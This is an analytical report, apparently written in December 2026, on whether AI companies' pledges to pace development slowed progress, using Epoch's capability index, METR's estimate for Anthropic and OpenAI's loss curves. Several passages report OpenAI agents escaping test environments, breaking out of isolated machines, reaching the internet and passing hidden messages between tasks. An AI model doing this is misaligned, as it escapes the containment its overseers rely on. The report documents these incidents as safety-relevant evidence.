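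China's official position is more complicated than either side of this argument suggests. In October 2023 the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control. A framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee in September 2024 went further and listed the risk that AI might one day copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Chinese authorities have therefore acknowledged the danger that worries Amodei, but they have not proposed slowing down because of it. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for AI agents and similar products to reach more than 90 percent adoption by 2030. That target concerns the use of AI, not the training of more powerful models, but a government trying to spread AI quickly through the economy has little reason to discourage the companies that make it.

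China also wants international bodies to have a role. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. At the United Nations that September, more than 200 prominent people and a number of organisations called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow. Two days later an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. By early December 2026, governments showed no sign of agreeing on red lines.

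During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move in a footnote. If an AI system escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, a call could keep the second government from mistaking the accident for an act of war. Scher and colleagues had listed a hotline among the first steps towards a treaty, before any limit on training.

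By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, despite the progress at the summit, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). This was consistent with accepting a hotline, because under a hotline each side can keep racing and only has to report accidents.

Amodei's own plan would also be hard for China's government to accept. In its 2023 initiative, the government objected to technological barriers and to coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, and it sees American export controls that way. Amodei's second step relies on those controls to preserve the American lead, while in his third, he asks China to slow down alongside the country that imposes them. An American president could offer to relax the controls in exchange for limits that inspectors can verify, but Amodei wants to maintain them during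 the talks.

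## Whether development slowed: the measurements to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their training. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed the decision to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety rules.

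OpenAI stopped training again for 11 days from 20 September, after its agents escaped from a secure test environment a second time. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI had made since July were not enough.

Anthropic's delays came later. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said that several voluntary steps showed the company believed in the law he was proposing. The table lists the two that affect timing, along with OpenAI's.

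| Company | What it delayed | For how long | What prompted the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August | The July attack and the evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI | Training | 11 days from 20 September | A second escape |
| Anthropic | Its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Amodei's pledge to pace |
| Anthropic | Using a more capable new model to help build others | 14 days | Amodei's pledge to pace |

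OpenAI's August stop came before Altman endorsed pacing, though an older written promise may have helped, since OpenAI had set the "Critical" level in advance. The September stop began eight days after his endorsement, but OpenAI's agents had just escaped, which was a good reason to stop regardless of its views on the pace of AI. Only Anthropic's delays are direct evidence that a public pledge to pace development changed a company's plans.

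Companies can also hold back for other reasons. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in August that cynics might suspect them of trying to control spending before going public, or of running out of chips.

Much work continued during the delays. Ten days after announcing the August stop, OpenAI started training a more powerful model. During the September stop, it held its developer conference and had its strongest models attack its own training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to break out of isolated virtual computers, reach the internet and pass messages between supposedly separate tasks. OpenAI strengthened the barriers before resuming training, so it used the time for safety. Anthropic's six-week delay applies to one pretraining run, and the company can still improve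 its existing models.

### A scale built from many tests

A single test is a poor measure of AI progress because models soon score close to 100 percent on it. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch assigns each model an ability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. A model's expected score on a test is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))), where *a* measures how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones.

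A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If *a* is 1, one more unit of ability raises the score to 73 percent, a second to 88 percent and a third to 95 percent. Because each further unit adds less to the score on any one test, Epoch AI has to keep adding harder tests. The index is useful for following a trend, but nobody knows whether a ten-point gain near the top represents the same improvement as one lower down.

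Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 and broke the record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI gave both scores in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*. On 17 November it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record.

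At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points (14 × 42/365). OpenAI's 11-day stop equals about 0.4 points and its two-week stop about 0.5, for a total of about one point, compared with the five points between the two record models. The one-point estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that all progress stopped on those days.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The public index covers models that outsiders can test, so it misses those that companies keep for their own use. METR studied some of these at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, headcount and the use of AI.

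In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. A computer can grade these tasks, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

METR found that Anthropic's version of the capabilities index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a commenter who redrew METR's graph (dprkay, 2026) puts the newer trend at 29 points a year, which implies an older one of about 15.

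Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but thought that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

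The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments begun that year. OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which use a lot of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's progress did not accelerate in this way until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later, in which case each company accelerated once, rather than the whole field accelerating twice.

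This explanation fits METR's finding that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. The cause also matters for predicting future progress, because a better training method might raise the rate once, while AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising it. But the explanation doesn't change the finding that Anthropic was moving faster than before.

The scores of Anthropic's public models could also reflect a single jump when the company introduced its larger Mythos models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Including the recent unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. dprkay thinks there could have been a jump followed by a more modest acceleration.

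Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, but a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have been especially useful for judging whether the company was pacing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it thought the August risk report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

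METR measured Anthropic's speed over a year that fell almost entirely before 12 September, when Amodei, the company's chief executive, published his first essay asking everyone to slow down. METR's work at the company ended less than seven weeks later, so the finding is not evidence that his call for pacing failed.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November OpenAI published a different measure, pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss for each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, and the model's loss is the average over the whole text. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 60 percent has a loss of 0.51. Researchers also report perplexity,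 which is e raised to the loss, so loss is also called "log-perplexity".

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model assigned to the correct token grew by about 2 percent a year before the change and 17 percent a year after it.

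The factor of seven depends on how one fits the lines, and other fits give between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on and that it changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

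The commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If so, some of the 2026 gains should be credited to 2024 and 2025. Spreading all the progress since the start of 2024 evenly gives a fall of roughly 0.057 a year, about 2.6 times the old rate rather than seven times. On this reading, OpenAI's pretraining progress still sped up, but its future progress would probably be slower than the 2026 line suggests.

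Neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching acceleration in early 2026. Techkoll describes a reason that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use longer answers with more reasoning steps, and that ability can raise test scores even if the loss hardly changes. In the clearest example, from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the index, largely because of reinforcement learning. At 14 points a year, the 22-point gap equals about 19 months of progress.

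This is a problem for anyone who wants to pace AI by limiting pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits, based partly on loss, that companies would not cross until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing his company's loss curve too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Anthropic warned that companies might respond to a limit by getting more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, or by using the wait to find better training methods.

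### Delaying one run and stopping everything

Those two objections also apply to Anthropic's own six-week delay. Researchers can spend the six weeks on reinforcement learning, and the chips set aside for the delayed run can do other work. If half of a company's progress comes from pretraining and the other half continues as usual, a six-week delay to pretraining sets the company back about three weeks, or 0.8 points at the older rate.

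The delayed run may also start with better methods, so the finished model may be better, though later. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, the rate assumed in the MIRI draft treaty, a run that begins six weeks late gets about 14 percent more out of the same chips. At sixtyfold a year, the highest rate Barnett cites, it gets 60 percent more.

Even a complete stop would have to be long to cancel out a large acceleration. A company that progresses *s* times as fast as last year would have to stop for a fraction 1 − 1/*s* of the year to gain only as much as it did last year. At double the speed, that is half the year. The table applies this formula to METR's estimates.

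| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Complete stop needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| All developers | 1.4 times | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic, lower end of the interval | 1.5 times | 4 months |
| Anthropic, central estimate | 1.9 times | 5.7 months |
| Anthropic, upper end of the interval | 2.8 times | 7.7 months |

A company that stopped completely for six weeks of the year would need to work only 13 percent faster in the remaining weeks to make up the lost progress. If it worked twice as fast in those weeks, it would make about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before.

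That standard is demanding, though, because Amodei and Altman promised a slower pace than there would otherwise have been, and a company can keep that promise while moving faster than last year. A short delay may also be useful if evaluators learn something important from it. For example, before OpenAI resumed training, it had its own models look for ways out of its test environment, and they found several.

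### The missing comparison

Whether the pledges slowed AI development depends on how fast it would have gone without them, which nobody observed. If Anthropic moved at 1.9 times its old speed but would have moved at 2.2 times had its staff not become more cautious, METR's analysis would still show a speedup.

The measurements are also too imprecise to detect small effects. Anthropic's starting rate was 15 points a year, so by METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, its new rate could be about 23 to 42 points a year. At 29 points a year, a six-week stop would reduce progress by 3.3 points, which is easy to miss in a range that wide.

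There are few good comparisons between companies that promised to slow down and companies that did not. The heads of four leading companies endorsed pacing on the same day. Companies that did not join them may differ in other ways, such as how many chips they have. They also learn from the leaders' published work and products, so a slowdown at OpenAI or Anthropic could slow them too, and the difference between the groups would then be smaller than the real effect.

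Some effects will also take months to appear. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before Amodei announced the six-week delay, so the delay could not have affected its record. According to gw, outsiders estimate that the largest pretraining runs take three to four months. If Anthropic would otherwise have started its next run on 30 November, a six-week delay moves the start to 11 January 2027 and the end to April or May. Reinforcement learning and testing come after that, so public test scores are unlikely to show the effect before the spring of 2027.

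There is even less data on most other companies. Outsiders can test their public models, but their loss figures are unpublished, and Mowshowitz has called on Google and other developers to release them. The two published loss curves, from OpenAI and Anthropic, are hard to compare because the companies used different text. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

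### How a real slowdown would appear

Companies' own forecasts may be the best substitute for the missing comparison. Anthropic showed METR its forecasts of how a future model would perform, though METR could not publish the details. If a company gave an evaluator such a forecast before a delay, along with its planned dates and compute, the evaluator could later check how far the model fell short. This check would work even if the company were still moving faster than the year before. A company could exaggerate its forecast to make any result look like restraint, so the evaluator would also need to see the company's earlier forecasts and how accurate they were.

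Compute records would help too. A company that is pacing should be able to show that it left chips idle or moved them from capability research to safety. METR's cancelled check would have examined roughly this. Records of how a company uses its unreleased models in research would also be useful.

A large slowdown would eventually show up in test scores. If Anthropic's progress halved from 29 points a year, its models would be about seven points below the old trend after six months, more than the gap between the two record models. If progress fell by a tenth, they would be only a point and a half below the trend, too little to be sure that anything had changed. Loss and test scores would both have to fall behind their trends to show that development had slowed, because a company can switch its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

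Epoch AI already has a method for detecting changes in pace. It prepares the scores in four ways and fits eight curves to each version. One of the four ways keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The researchers were looking for an acceleration, so the slowest of the eight curves has a constant rate. To look for a slowdown, they would probably need to add a curve that flattens.

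A gap between releases would be much weaker evidence of a slowdown. In August, Siegler thought the frontier looked "sort of paused" because Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back. That month, METR's staff were at Anthropic gathering the data from which they concluded that its progress had doubled. Tests can also make progress look slower than it is. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When the best models get nearly every question right, their scores level off even if the models keep improving.
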